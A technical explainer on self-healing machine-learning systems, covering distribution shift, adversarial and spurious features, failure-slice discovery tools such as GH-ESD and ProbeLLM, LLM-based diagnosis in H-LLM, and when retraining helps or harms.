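# Self-healing machine-learning systems: retraining on discovered failures and reducing reliance on non-robust features

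## What the repair loop is and what it tries to fix

A self-healing machine-learning system consists of a model in use and a mechanism that detects the model's failures, diagnoses them, changes the model and checks the change. Software engineers use "self-healing" in much the same sense. For example, *Learning Recovery Strategies for Dynamic Self-healing in Reactive Systems* (2024) describes a framework in which monitors detect a fault, a learning component extracts recovery strategies from how users or automated agents respond, and the program adapts its behaviour while it runs. Machine learning adds the difficulty that an unchanged model with no bugs can still get worse because the patterns it learned no longer fit the data.

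*Self-Healing Machine Learning* (Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2024) divides the repair loop into monitoring, diagnosis, adaptation and testing. Monitoring measures how well the model does on incoming data. Diagnosis is the search for a reason when the model does badly, such as a faulty sensor or a type of customer who hardly appeared in the training data. Adaptation is the change made in response, such as retraining, cleaning the data or swapping in another model. Testing compares the candidate changes on relevant data. The best one goes into service, and monitoring resumes. People can do all of this by hand, and the "self" in self-healing refers to how much of it runs without them.

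### Distribution shift

Models in use often degrade because of distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model receives later. A supervised model learns from pairs of an input x and a label y, and their joint distribution factors in two ways: P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on models of student learning, classifies shifts by the factor that changes.

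In covariate shift, the input distribution P(x) changes but P(y|x), the rule linking inputs to labels, does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. In label shift, the label distribution P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives a medical example in which prevention makes an infection rarer, but patients who have it show the same clinical picture as before. In concept drift, P(y|x) itself changes. For example, the same loan application might be a good risk one year and a bad one in the recession that follows. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls concept drift perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, since P(y|x) is what a supervised model estimates.

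Definitions of concept drift vary. The student-learning paper counts a change as concept drift only if P(x) stays fixed, while Rauba and colleagues and a survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), require only that P(y|x) change. Under the wider definition, concept drift and a change in the inputs can happen together, and in practice they often will.

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the training distribution. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from a different distribution. A model has one ID accuracy but a separate OOD accuracy for each other distribution, so a claim that a repair "raised OOD accuracy" is hard to interpret without knowing which distribution the model was tested on.

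### Two meanings of "non-robust"

Much of the repair literature attributes failures to non-robust features. A feature is any number one can compute from the input, such as the brightness of a patch or how furry an image looks. It is non-robust if it predicts the label in training but later stops doing so. Researchers have two separate causes of this in mind, which are someone slightly perturbing the input and a shift in the distribution.

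Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined the adversarial version. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and rescale every feature f so that it has mean zero and variance one. The feature is useful if E[y·f(x)], the average of label times feature over the data, is at least some positive number ρ. It is robustly useful if

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

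for some positive γ. Here Δ(x) is the set of changes that an attacker may make to x, for instance all changes below a certain size, and "inf" stands for the lowest value the attacker can force. An adversarially non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. It helps on ordinary inputs, and a small, deliberately chosen change can reverse it. Ordinary training takes no account of the second test. It minimises average error, so any useful feature lowers the loss, fragile or not, and the experiments that Ilyas and colleagues ran on altered image datasets indicate that standard image collections contain plenty of fragile ones.

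Goh (2019) showed in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that, for linear features, robust usefulness equals ordinary usefulness minus a penalty proportional to the size of the permitted attack. If a feature has usefulness 0.6 and an attacker can lower its usefulness by 0.2, its robust usefulness is 0.4. If the attacker can lower it by 1, its robust usefulness is −0.4, which means that under attack the feature points to the wrong label on average.

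Goh also found that the formula can classify a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one as "useful and non-robust", a flaw because the predictive part of the mixture is robust. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their framework permits such mixtures but replied that their experimental results rule them out as the explanation. When Goh wrote, no definition yet separated these mixtures from features that are themselves both predictive and fragile, so the formula is best treated as a working tool.

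A spurious feature, or shortcut, correlates with the label in the training data for reasons that need not hold elsewhere, so it can cause errors without an attacker. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to something irrelevant to the intended way of solving the task. The background of a photograph is spurious if the task is to recognise a bird by its body, but relevant if the task is to classify habitats. Some of these correlations exist in the world (waterbirds do spend more time near water), and others arise from how people collected the data, as when only one class of photographs carries a photographer's signature. Either way, training-set statistics alone cannot settle which features are spurious, because that depends on the intended task, which someone has to specify.

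The bird example comes from Waterbirds, a widely used test. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

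A standard image network fitted every group in the training set perfectly. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, with the groups weighted as in training, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever predefined group it handles worst, was only 60.0%. The average barely reflects the low score because the groups that break the pattern are so small.

Waterbirds remains in use, but later work has found problems with it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species inside the minority group and found that most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy fell by about 34.7% for one method that had slightly outperformed the paper's own on the original data. The paper also reports results on a version with corrected labels, so some of the original labels were wrong.

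### Why one repair may not fix both

A photograph's background can be both spurious and adversarially robust, because it covers many pixels and a tiny perturbation does not easily turn a forest into a lake. Conversely, a faint texture in the plumage might stay predictive in every habitat and still be easy for an attacker to reverse. A repair that finds the texture is not guaranteed to find the background.

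Retraining on failures can even make a model rely more on spurious features, which merely correlate with the outcome, as opposed to core features, which determine it. Adversarial training, the usual defence against attacks, trains a model on inputs altered to make the current version fail. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed it in a linear model with both kinds of feature. Under an ℓ2 limit, which caps the overall size of the change, an attacker can concentrate the whole change on the core features if the model uses only those, but has to divide it if the model also uses spurious ones. Training therefore shifts weight onto the spurious features. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each input value separately, so the attacker can alter every value by the full amount, and the effect appears only if the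 spurious features are on a larger scale than the core ones.

Moayeri and colleagues then examined twenty adversarially trained image networks. On Waterbirds, all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models had a wider accuracy gap between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds than their standard counterparts did. Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy, but a second comparison suggests that a general decline doesn't fully explain the wider gap. On images with added noise and blur, which leave objects in their usual surroundings, the adversarially trained models lost about as much accuracy as their lower ordinary accuracy would predict. On photographs of household objects with unfamiliar backgrounds, angles and viewpoints, they lost more than it would predict.

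Removing a spurious feature could also reduce adversarial robustness. When the same researchers tinted small photographs so that the tint correlated with the class, a stronger correlation gave higher accuracy under attack, as long as the test images kept the tint. They admit that the example is contrived.

More recent work suggests that the conflict depends on the data. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that ℓ∞ perturbations made classifiers less dependent on the spurious feature when its correlation with the label was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, ℓ∞ perturbations still reduced this dependence if the core feature separated the classes more easily than the spurious one. If the spurious feature separated them more easily, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations could increase the dependence. These results come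 from linear classifiers on synthetic data, and the researchers say that separability is hard to measure in real data. Someone repairing a real image model would therefore struggle to know in advance which case applies, which is a good reason to test for both failures after any repair.

### A running example

In a simple example, a classifier chooses between two equally common labels using two features, each of which points to one of the labels. The robust feature agrees with the true label 80% of the time, in training and everywhere else. The spurious feature agrees 95% of the time in training. Given the true label, the two features are independent, so an error in one does not change the probability of an error in the other. "Robust" here means robust to distribution shift; the example does not specify whether an attacker could flip either feature.

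The best classifier on the training distribution adds up the log-odds from independent pieces of evidence. The log-odds of an answer are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the alternative's. The robust feature contributes ln(0.80/0.20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in favour of the label it points to, and the spurious feature contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94. Whenever the two disagree, the classifier follows the spurious feature, so its answers are the same as if the robust feature did not exist.

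| How often the spurious feature agrees with the label | Accuracy of the best training classifier | Accuracy using only the robust feature |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 95% | 80% |
| 50% (pure noise) | 50% | 80% |
| 10% (mostly reversed) | 10% | 80% |

The lower two rows show the test conditions that *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) aims to handle, where the correlation between a spurious attribute and the label weakens or inverts. The robust feature's usefulness, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, is 0.6 (0.80 − 0.20) throughout. The spurious feature's usefulness starts at 0.9, then drops to 0 when the feature is noise and to −0.8 when it is mostly reversed. Standard training relies more on the spurious feature because it predicts the label better on the training data.

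The robust feature does affect how confident the classifier is. When both features agree, the classifier assigns their answer a probability of 98.7%, and when they disagree, it assigns the spurious feature's answer 82.6%. These probabilities match its accuracy in training, so it is well calibrated there. Once the spurious feature becomes noise, the classifier still assigns 98.7% to answers on which both features agree, but only 80% of those answers are right.

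Worst-group accuracy reveals the weakness before any shift happens. When the training data is split by whether the spurious feature matches the label, the classifier with the highest training accuracy scores 100% where it matches and 0% where it doesn't, while the robust-only classifier scores 80% on both groups. But the robust-only classifier is 15 points less accurate in distribution. It is more accurate overall only when the spurious feature matches the label less than 80% of the time, so whether switching to it counts as a repair depends on future data.

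In the lower rows, both P(x) and P(y|x) change, so the shift is concept drift under the wider definition but not the narrow one. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the bird is visible in the picture and determines the label whatever the background, so a change in how often birds and backgrounds match is a covariate shift.

There are three kinds of repair. The first retrains the model on the failures the loop has found, which in the example means giving it more cases where the spurious feature is wrong. The second removes non-robust features, or interactions between features, so that the model can no longer use them. The third keeps a standard model, trained only to minimise average error, and combines its outputs with those of a robust model that avoids non-robust features to make one prediction. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) uses this kind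 of combination, called an ensemble.

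## Finding groups of failures and diagnosing their cause

A team has to know which failures belong together before it can retrain a model on them. A hundred misclassified photographs of waterbirds in forests suggest a specific fault, whereas a single misclassified photograph may just be blurry or mislabelled. Researchers use the term "error slice" for a describable group of inputs on which a model errs far more often than on average. To measure worst-group accuracy, they have to define the groups beforehand, whereas slice discovery looks for groups that nobody has defined.

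### How slice discovery works

Most methods go through five steps:

1. Run the model on labelled data that it did not train on, and record its errors.
2. Put every input into a form that allows comparison. This can be an embedding (a list of numbers from a neural network, arranged so that similar inputs get similar lists) or a set of tags such as "night" or "partly hidden".
3. Look for groups of similar inputs with many errors.
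4. Describe each group in words, so that someone can collect more examples of it.
5. Check on fresh data that the model really does badly on inputs that fit the description.

In the running example, 1,000 new examples from the training distribution produce about 50 errors. The two features disagree on 230 of the examples, which include 40 of the errors, an error rate of 17.4%. On the 770 examples where the features agree, the error rate is 1.3%. A tool that records both features would therefore find the slice where they disagree. If it recorded only the robust feature, it would find no group with an unusually high error rate, because the classifier errs exactly when the spurious feature is wrong, and that happens 5% of the time whatever the robust feature's value. The features recorded in the second step therefore limit which failures the later steps can find and diagnose.

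Domino (2022) embeds images in a space shared with text and fits a statistical model of subgroups there. These groups start out as regions of that space and may not match any concept a person would recognise. LADDER (2025) relies on language instead. Like related methods, it attaches descriptive attributes to the inputs, then searches for attributes, or combinations of them, that go with poor performance. With interactive tools such as AdaVision (2023), a person does more of the work, proposing and refining descriptions of possible failures while the software retrieves images to test them.

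Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, start from hypotheses written as sentences. Their method targets object detection, where a model has to find each object in a picture, so a photograph can contain one failure and several successes. A large language model (LLM) first lists conditions likely to cause trouble, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, then captions regions of the actual images, and the LLM turns recurring details into further hypotheses. For each hypothesis and each object, the vision-language model answers whether the object fits. The method converts the model's raw scores z for "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1:

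c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as c rises. The method keeps only objects with c above 0.5, sorts them by c, and fits a line of error against c in a window that slides along the list. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. The hypothesis about dumpsters that look like trucks passed this test. The one about very distant cars failed because their errors showed no consistent trend, and there were too few cars hidden behind trees to judge that hypothesis.

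Researchers usually score slice discovery methods by Precision@10, the share of the ten inputs a method ranks highest for a slice that belong to it. Zhang and colleagues compared methods on three image-classification datasets with known shortcuts: Waterbirds; CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which blonde hair correlates with gender; and NICO++, in which they could set how strongly an object correlates with its surroundings.

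| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ at 75% / 90% / 95% correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.24 / 0.25 / 0.27 |
| LADDER | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.32 / 0.52 / 0.54 |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 / 0.66 / 0.69 |

Domino has a perfect score on Waterbirds, so that dataset no longer separates the methods. NICO++ still does, and even GH-ESD gets about a third of its top ten wrong there. The comparison leaves out AdaVision, and the researchers who ran it had built one of the methods compared.

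For object detection, GH-ESD was tested on a new benchmark of more than 12,000 images. Three experienced researchers studied the errors of several models and defined 42 slices, half for detection and half for segmentation (tracing an object's outline). Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices. On the detection slices, GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73, against 0.63 for the best tag-based method, HiBug2, and 0.28 for an embedding method adapted to the task. Over the top twenty inputs, GH-ESD's precision fell to 0.66. The benchmark probably overstates how well every method works, because the researchers replaced the model's prediction with the correct answer wherever an error belonged to none of the chosen slices. In real use, a tool has to find slices among many errors that fit no pattern.

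### Searching for failures in language models

Image tools usually search a fixed collection. A tool that tests a language model can also write new questions and steer towards those that cause failures. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a search with a limited budget. The system starts with questions from an existing benchmark and grows two trees of new ones. In the "macro" tree, an LLM writes questions on topics unlike those already covered. In the "micro" tree, it makes small changes to an earlier question, such as swapping a name or attribute, to see whether a failure recurs.

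To decide which question v to build on next, the system adds a bonus for neglected questions to the observed failure rate:

score(v) = p(v) + β √( ln N(u) / N(v) )

Here p(v) is the share of v's offspring that the target model got wrong, N(v) is the number of times the search has expanded v, N(u) is the same count for v's parent, and β sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose β is 0.5 and the search has expanded the parent 12 times. A question with 6 failures in 10 attempts scores 0.85, and one with 1 failure in 2 attempts scores 1.06. The search picks the second question, despite its lower failure rate, because two attempts are too few to estimate that rate well.

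ProbeLLM uses only questions with definite answers and lets the question-writing model check them by running code or searching the web, because a wrong answer key would make a correct response look like a failure. Grouping the failures by embeddings of the questions alone would tend to sort them by topic, so the system adds a description of what went wrong before computing each embedding. A clustering algorithm then finds dense groups and marks the rest as noise. An LLM writes a description of each group from a few typical failures, plus failures from the group's edge, each paired with a similar question that the target model answered correctly. The pairs help the LLM avoid claiming too much.

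Huang and colleagues compared the number of failure groups that ProbeLLM and ordinary benchmarks revealed in four models. ProbeLLM revealed 11 groups for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against 2 from the benchmarks, and 19 for Llama 3.1 8B, against 4. On Llama, 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions produced errors, depending on the starting benchmark, against 38% to 67% for AutoDetect, an earlier tool. These percentages measure the search's efficiency, not how often Llama fails in ordinary use, because the search deliberately looks for failures. The restriction to questions with definite answers also excludes failures in open-ended work such as advice or long reports. Huang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each report that retraining models on the failures their tool found improved performance on the targeted cases.

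### How discovery goes wrong

ProbeLLM's clustering left between 32% and 51% of failures ungrouped, depending on the target model. On Llama it left 37% ungrouped, compared with 61% and 77% for the two rival tools. Grouping failures by tags can miss the cause. The tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden", for example, don't record what hides the bicycle, and a detector may fail only when a person hides it. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, HiBug2 produced 3,666 tag combinations, of which 36% were relevant to a known slice, while GH-ESD produced 102 hypotheses, of which 74% were relevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged relevance, so the comparison may somewhat overstate GH-ESD's advantage.

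Testing thousands of groups also produces chance findings. Suppose a model has no real slices because it errs on 5% of inputs of every kind, and a tool examines 3,666 groups of ten inputs each. The probability of at least three errors in a group of ten is about 1.15%, so on average about 42 groups will have an error rate of 30% or more, six times the model's average. Each could be given a plausible description. If the tool then draws ten fresh inputs for each of the 42, on average fewer than one will reach 30% again. The fifth step of slice discovery is meant to catch these chance findings, and a team that skipped it would try to repair faults that don't exist.

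GH-ESD's slope test gives some protection, but it keeps the steepest slope from many overlapping windows, some with as few as five objects. The largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. The researchers also tried a rank-correlation test with a standard correction for multiple testing. It performed about as well on their benchmark, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.78 against 0.77 for the slope test, so a cautious user would probably prefer it.

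Slices that nobody thought to look for are the hardest to find. GH-ESD's Precision@10 was 0.62 with only the hypotheses that the LLM proposed from general knowledge, 0.21 with only those drawn from the images, and 0.73 with both. Most of its success came from difficulties that an informed person could have listed in advance. And if a shortcut never fails in the evaluation data, there are no errors to group. For example, grouping errors cannot reveal that a bird classifier relies on the background if the evaluation data contains only waterbirds at sea and landbirds in forests.

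### Looking inside the model for unknown shortcuts

Explanation methods seem to avoid that problem, since they show what a model responds to even when its answers are right. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three types in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Feature attribution produces a heatmap of the parts of an image that mattered to the prediction. Concept activation measures how far a prediction depends on an idea the user specifies, such as stripes. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction.

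The researchers added a shortcut to one class of training images, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as spurious if adding the shortcut to images of other classes switched its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every shortcut. Because they knew which networks relied on which shortcut, they could check whether the explanations were correct.

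The heatmaps were fairly good at showing a known, visible signal. On tagged hand X-rays, their similarity to the correct map ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. But they also raised false alarms. When a network ignored the tag, its heatmaps for tagged X-rays still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to a map that highlights only the tag. Concept activation raised fewer false alarms and picked out the tag and the stripes, but only if they were on the list of concepts. Neither heatmaps nor concept activation reliably revealed the blurred background. Vision networks can also pick up other signals that people rarely notice, such as traces of camera settings.

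The researchers then simulated a user who doesn't know about the tag and inspects only untagged images. For three of the four heatmap methods, the spurious and normal networks produced rather different maps, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42. This difference would be little help in practice, because an engineer usually has no normal network to compare with, and no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. The rankings of ordinary concepts did not differ detectably between the two kinds of network.

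A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, gave a similar result. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who did not know about possible shortcuts gave the classifier that relied on a shortcut a median of 4 if they saw only its predictions and 3 if they also saw any type of explanation. The explanations made them more hesitant but did not lead them to reject it. Among participants warned about possible shortcuts, only those using concept activation gave it a median below the midpoint, at 2.

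These tests covered image networks and the explanation methods of their time, so they don't rule out better tools. But concept activation and GH-ESD have the same limit, since both work best when someone has already listed the shortcut. A team can add to the list with an LLM and can collect test data in which likely shortcuts fail, but neither step guarantees that the list is complete.

### From a group of failures to a cause

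You can describe a slice well without knowing why the model fails on it, and different causes can produce the same fall in accuracy. Suppose the measured accuracy of the classifier in the running example drops from 95% to 59%. The spurious feature may have weakened, so that it now agrees with the true label only 59% of the time. Or a faulty sensor may have replaced 80% of the recorded labels with coin flips. In that case the classifier still predicts 95% of the true labels correctly, but its measured accuracy is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59%.

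If the spurious feature has weakened, retraining on new data produces a classifier that follows the robust feature, and accuracy recovers to 80%. If the sensor is at fault, the model needs no repair. A monitor that tracks only accuracy cannot distinguish the two causes. Comparing the robust feature with the recorded labels can distinguish them in this example, because the two agree 80% of the time when the spurious feature has weakened but only 56% of the time when the sensor is at fault.

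Rauba and colleagues built their framework around this problem. They call ordinary drift-handling methods "reason-agnostic", because such methods respond to any drop in accuracy with an action fixed in advance. In their own framework, each of the four stages of the repair loop is a mathematical function:

- The monitor takes in the data so far and outputs a degradation score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that degradation is more likely.
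- The diagnosis is a probability distribution ζ over a finite list of possible causes.
- A policy π turns the diagnosis into a probability distribution over possible actions.
- The test estimates the expected loss of the model that each action would produce on current data, and selects the action with the lowest.

One example is a model that predicts diabetes. The monitor outputs 0.95. The diagnosis assigns a 95% probability to bad data, 3% to concept drift and 2% to overfitting. The policy proposes either deleting impossible values (such as ages above 200) and retraining, or adding terms for interactions between features. The system tests both options on new data, and the first performs better.

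### Confidence and correctness in a diagnosis

The framework measures how certain a diagnosis is by its entropy, the sum of −ζ(z) ln ζ(z) over all causes z. Entropy is zero if one cause has all the probability and greatest if every cause has the same share. The diabetes diagnosis has an entropy of 0.23, while an even split among three causes has an entropy of 1.10. Rauba and colleagues chose entropy because it is lower for more concentrated diagnoses, changes smoothly with the probabilities, and peaks when the diagnosis carries no information.

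They also prove that the best possible diagnosis has zero entropy if the policy draws one cause from the diagnosis and then chooses an action for that cause. Let L(z) be the average loss of the actions the policy takes for cause z. The expected loss of a diagnosis is then the average of the L(z), weighted by ζ(z). A weighted average is never lower than its smallest term, so no diagnosis beats one that puts all its weight on the cause with the smallest L(z).

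The converse does not hold, because entropy depends only on the set of probabilities, not on which cause has which. A diagnosis of 95% overfitting, 3% concept drift and 2% bad data has the same entropy as the one above. If the data really is bad, the policy's actions for bad data, concept drift and overfitting might lead to losses of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.40. Certainty about bad data would then give a loss of 0.10, while certainty about overfitting would give 0.40, which is worse than the 0.27 from an even split. The theorem also defines the best diagnosis by how well the resulting actions work, so the "best" cause need not be the true one.

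This matters in H-LLM, the system the researchers built on the framework, which uses GPT-4 to make the diagnosis. Its prompts instruct the model to reduce entropy while being correct, and include the lines "Prioritize making more confident beliefs. Avoid being uncertain." Low entropy may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the evidence. In one published output, GPT-4 was "extremely confident" that each of eight variables had caused the degradation, on evidence such as a rise in average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, from 5.699 to 5.730. When a second prompt asked for probabilities that add up to 100%, it gave each variable 12.5%, which doesn't favor any of them as the cause.

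### When retraining does harm

The paper's main example of harmful retraining is a faulty sensor that, for one batch only, makes 80% of the labels independent of the inputs. A model retrained on that batch learns mostly noise, and Rauba and colleagues argue that it would do worse than if it had not been retrained. They did not test this experimentally.

In the running example, retraining on a large corrupted batch makes the classifier much less confident. Its answers stay the same, because the spurious feature still predicts the noisy labels slightly better than the robust one does. But when both features agree, the retrained classifier assigns their answer a probability of 60%, down from 98.7%. Log loss, the average of −ln(probability assigned to the right answer), measures the damage, and lower is better. Once the sensor works again, the old classifier's log loss is 0.16 and the retrained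 one's is 0.54. A small batch could do further damage, since the noise might by chance change some of the answers too.

The test stage won't necessarily prevent this. H-LLM tests its candidates on a "backtesting window", the data that arrives between a sudden shift and the moment the monitor detects it. If the sensor is still faulty in that window, the labels there are mostly random. The old classifier makes confident predictions that often disagree with those labels, so its log loss is 1.55, compared with 0.68 for the retrained one. The test would therefore select the harmful action. A repair loop needs some labels that are known to be reliable on independent grounds, such as a small set that people have checked by hand.

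### What the H-LLM experiments found

H-LLM runs after a standard drift detector flags a change. It gives GPT-4 summary statistics from before and after the change, along with the deployed model's accuracy in different ranges of each variable, and prompts it several times for possible causes. GPT-4 also proposes repairs, which can be general suggestions, groups of data to delete, or groups that need a separate model. In the experiments, the system often could not carry out the general suggestions, such as adding new variables, so it relied mostly on the other two. A full cycle takes 20 to 40 seconds.

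The main experiment used simulated patients with eight measurements each, including age, blood pressure and insulin. The researchers generated 100,000 patients using one rule for who has diabetes and 100,000 using a very different rule. They also corrupted some values in the second set by multiplying them by a large factor. The table shows accuracy after the change when three of the eight columns contained corrupted values.

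| Share of values corrupted in each column | No retraining | Retraining on new data | H-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 77% | 95% |
| 5% | 44% | 69% | 90% |
| 10% | 45% | 66% | 82% |
| 20% | 46% | 61% | 70% |
| 30% | 48% | 55% | 57% |
| 50% | 49% | 51% | 52% |

H-LLM has a large lead when a few values are wrong, but when 30% or 50% are wrong, repeatedly retraining on a sliding window of recent data does about as well. Plain retraining also beats doing nothing in every row, so the experiment does not reproduce the faulty-sensor case. In this experiment the rule had changed and the faults were in the inputs, whereas in the sensor example the rule had stayed the same and the faults were in the labels.

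The winning action was always to remove corrupted data and retrain on the rest, but none of the competing methods removed outliers. A fair baseline would have been a fixed rule that deletes extreme values before every retraining, with no diagnosis or language model. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from diagnosis and how much came from deleting ages near 190.

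A further experiment used five public datasets on flights, poker hands, weather, electricity and forest types. The researchers multiplied some features by a constant at test time and assumed that labels arrived late. H-LLM identified and reversed the distortion. When the corruption was varied in one of two ways, H-LLM scored 73% on forest types against 52% for the best alternative, and 56% on flights against 54%. The benefit also depended on the model being repaired. On the weather data, H-LLM scored 30 points higher than no retraining with linear discriminant analysis, a simple linear method, but only 4 points higher with XGBoost, a strong method that combines many decision trees.

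The researchers also removed the four stages one at a time. With all four, accuracy on the diabetes task was 76%. Removing any one of monitoring, diagnosis or actions lowered it to 52%, the same as with no repair. This was inevitable for monitoring and actions, since without them the system never starts a repair or never carries one out. The result for testing is more useful. When H-LLM implemented its first suggestion without testing it, accuracy was 62%, so testing added 14 percentage points, at least where the test data had reliable labels. Testing also protects against false alarms, because H-LLM keeps the existing model unless a candidate does better.

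### Simulated faults and real drift

Multiplying a value until a patient appears to be 190 years old leaves an obvious trace in a table of summary statistics. H-LLM's diagnoses improved as the corruption became more extreme, so they were weakest on subtle faults, and real drift is often subtle. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) directly compares simulated and real differences in labels. Its measure of change in P(y|x) detected a simulated corruption of 10% of the labels in an image dataset, but differences between real groups of annotators were too small for it to detect. The paper attributes this to the method's limited sensitivity and does not claim that the groups agreed.

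Real drift also differs in kind from the drift in H-LLM's experiments. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites earlier work in which a change in P(y|x) was the main cause of lost accuracy across many real examples. H-LLM's diabetes experiment did include such a change, but ordinary retraining dealt with it, and the diagnosis was useful because it found outliers. The experiments therefore support H-LLM best for gross data errors, and give little evidence on whether a language model can identify the cause of a slow change in customers or patients. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of degradation in medical systems, overstates the evidence when it describes H-LLM as having outperformed traditional methods in healthcare and finance, because the patients were simulated.

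Later research has mostly improved the diagnosis stage rather than the full loop. The 2025 paper on concept shift also introduces SGShift, which looks for the smallest set of features that has to change in a model's prediction rule to recover the lost accuracy. In tests on partly simulated data, it identified the shifted features much better than competing methods. *"Who experiences large model decay and why?"* (2025) combines diagnosis with the search for slices. Its method tests whether any subgroup has suffered a large loss, and then whether a shift in a few variables can explain the losses across subgroups. It flags any explanation that the data don't rule out, so with little data it could also flag wrong ones.

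For credit-scoring models, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) checks whether a different mix of borrowers explains the decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes whatever remains to the model itself. It would therefore also attribute to the model any data-pipeline fault that the first two checks missed. *TRACE* (2026) separates the effect of new data from the effect of replacing the model, which matters when the repair itself may have caused the failure. Its validation used simple two-dimensional synthetic datasets.

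Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, come closest to the sensor problem. They distinguish a change in the population from a fault in the pipeline that prepares the model's inputs, since either can cause the same visible shift. Their method recreates both changes on older data with known labels to estimate how well the model is doing now and how much repairing the pipeline would improve it, even if current labels are late or missing. Separating the two sources generally improved both estimates on real datasets, but the faults were again simulated.

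The term "self-healing" has spread to LLM agents, programs in which a language model calls other software to complete a task. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) reports 98.8% task success under deliberately introduced faults, compared with 94.5% for simply retrying. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) trains a small language model to trace an agent's mistake back through its earlier steps. Both systems recover a task in progress without changing the agent's underlying model. Like H-LLM, they have to diagnose failures, but their results don't show whether H-LLM's repairs work.

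### Matching causes to repairs

The table combines the repairs in H-LLM, the types of shift, and the cases above. Corrupted labels and concept drift are the easiest pair to confuse, because both change the relationship between inputs and recorded labels, while the inputs can look the same.

| Cause | Typical evidence | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted input values | Impossible or extreme values, such as negative insulin | Correct or delete them, then retrain if accuracy is still low |
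| Corrupted labels | Every feature suddenly predicts the recorded labels less well | Discard the batch, keep the model and fix the source |
| Covariate shift | Once-rare inputs become common, but their correct labels have not changed | Collect more labelled examples of those inputs and retrain |
| Concept drift | Trusted labels for similar inputs have changed | Retrain mainly on recent data |
| Drift within one group | Errors rise in one slice and stay level elsewhere | Retrain on that slice or give it its own model |
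| Reliance on a spurious feature | Errors concentrate where the feature and the label part ways | Add counterexamples or reduce the model's use of the feature |
| False alarm | No candidate beats the current model on trusted data | Leave the model alone |

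## Retraining on the failures found

The obvious way to repair a weak slice or a spurious feature is to retrain the model on more cases like the ones it got wrong. A team can collect new cases, for instance by searching a large image collection for waterbirds in forests. If the model failed because annotators had labelled similar inputs inconsistently, the team can relabel the old cases. It can also synthesise cases with an image generator or a language model. Another option is to keep the data unchanged and give known failures more weight in the loss, which on average has the same effect as copying them into the training set several times. Real images are the most trustworthy, but a slice that is rare in the training data is often rare everywhere. Synthetic images are easy to produce in bulk, but they may look unlike real ones or no longer match their labels.

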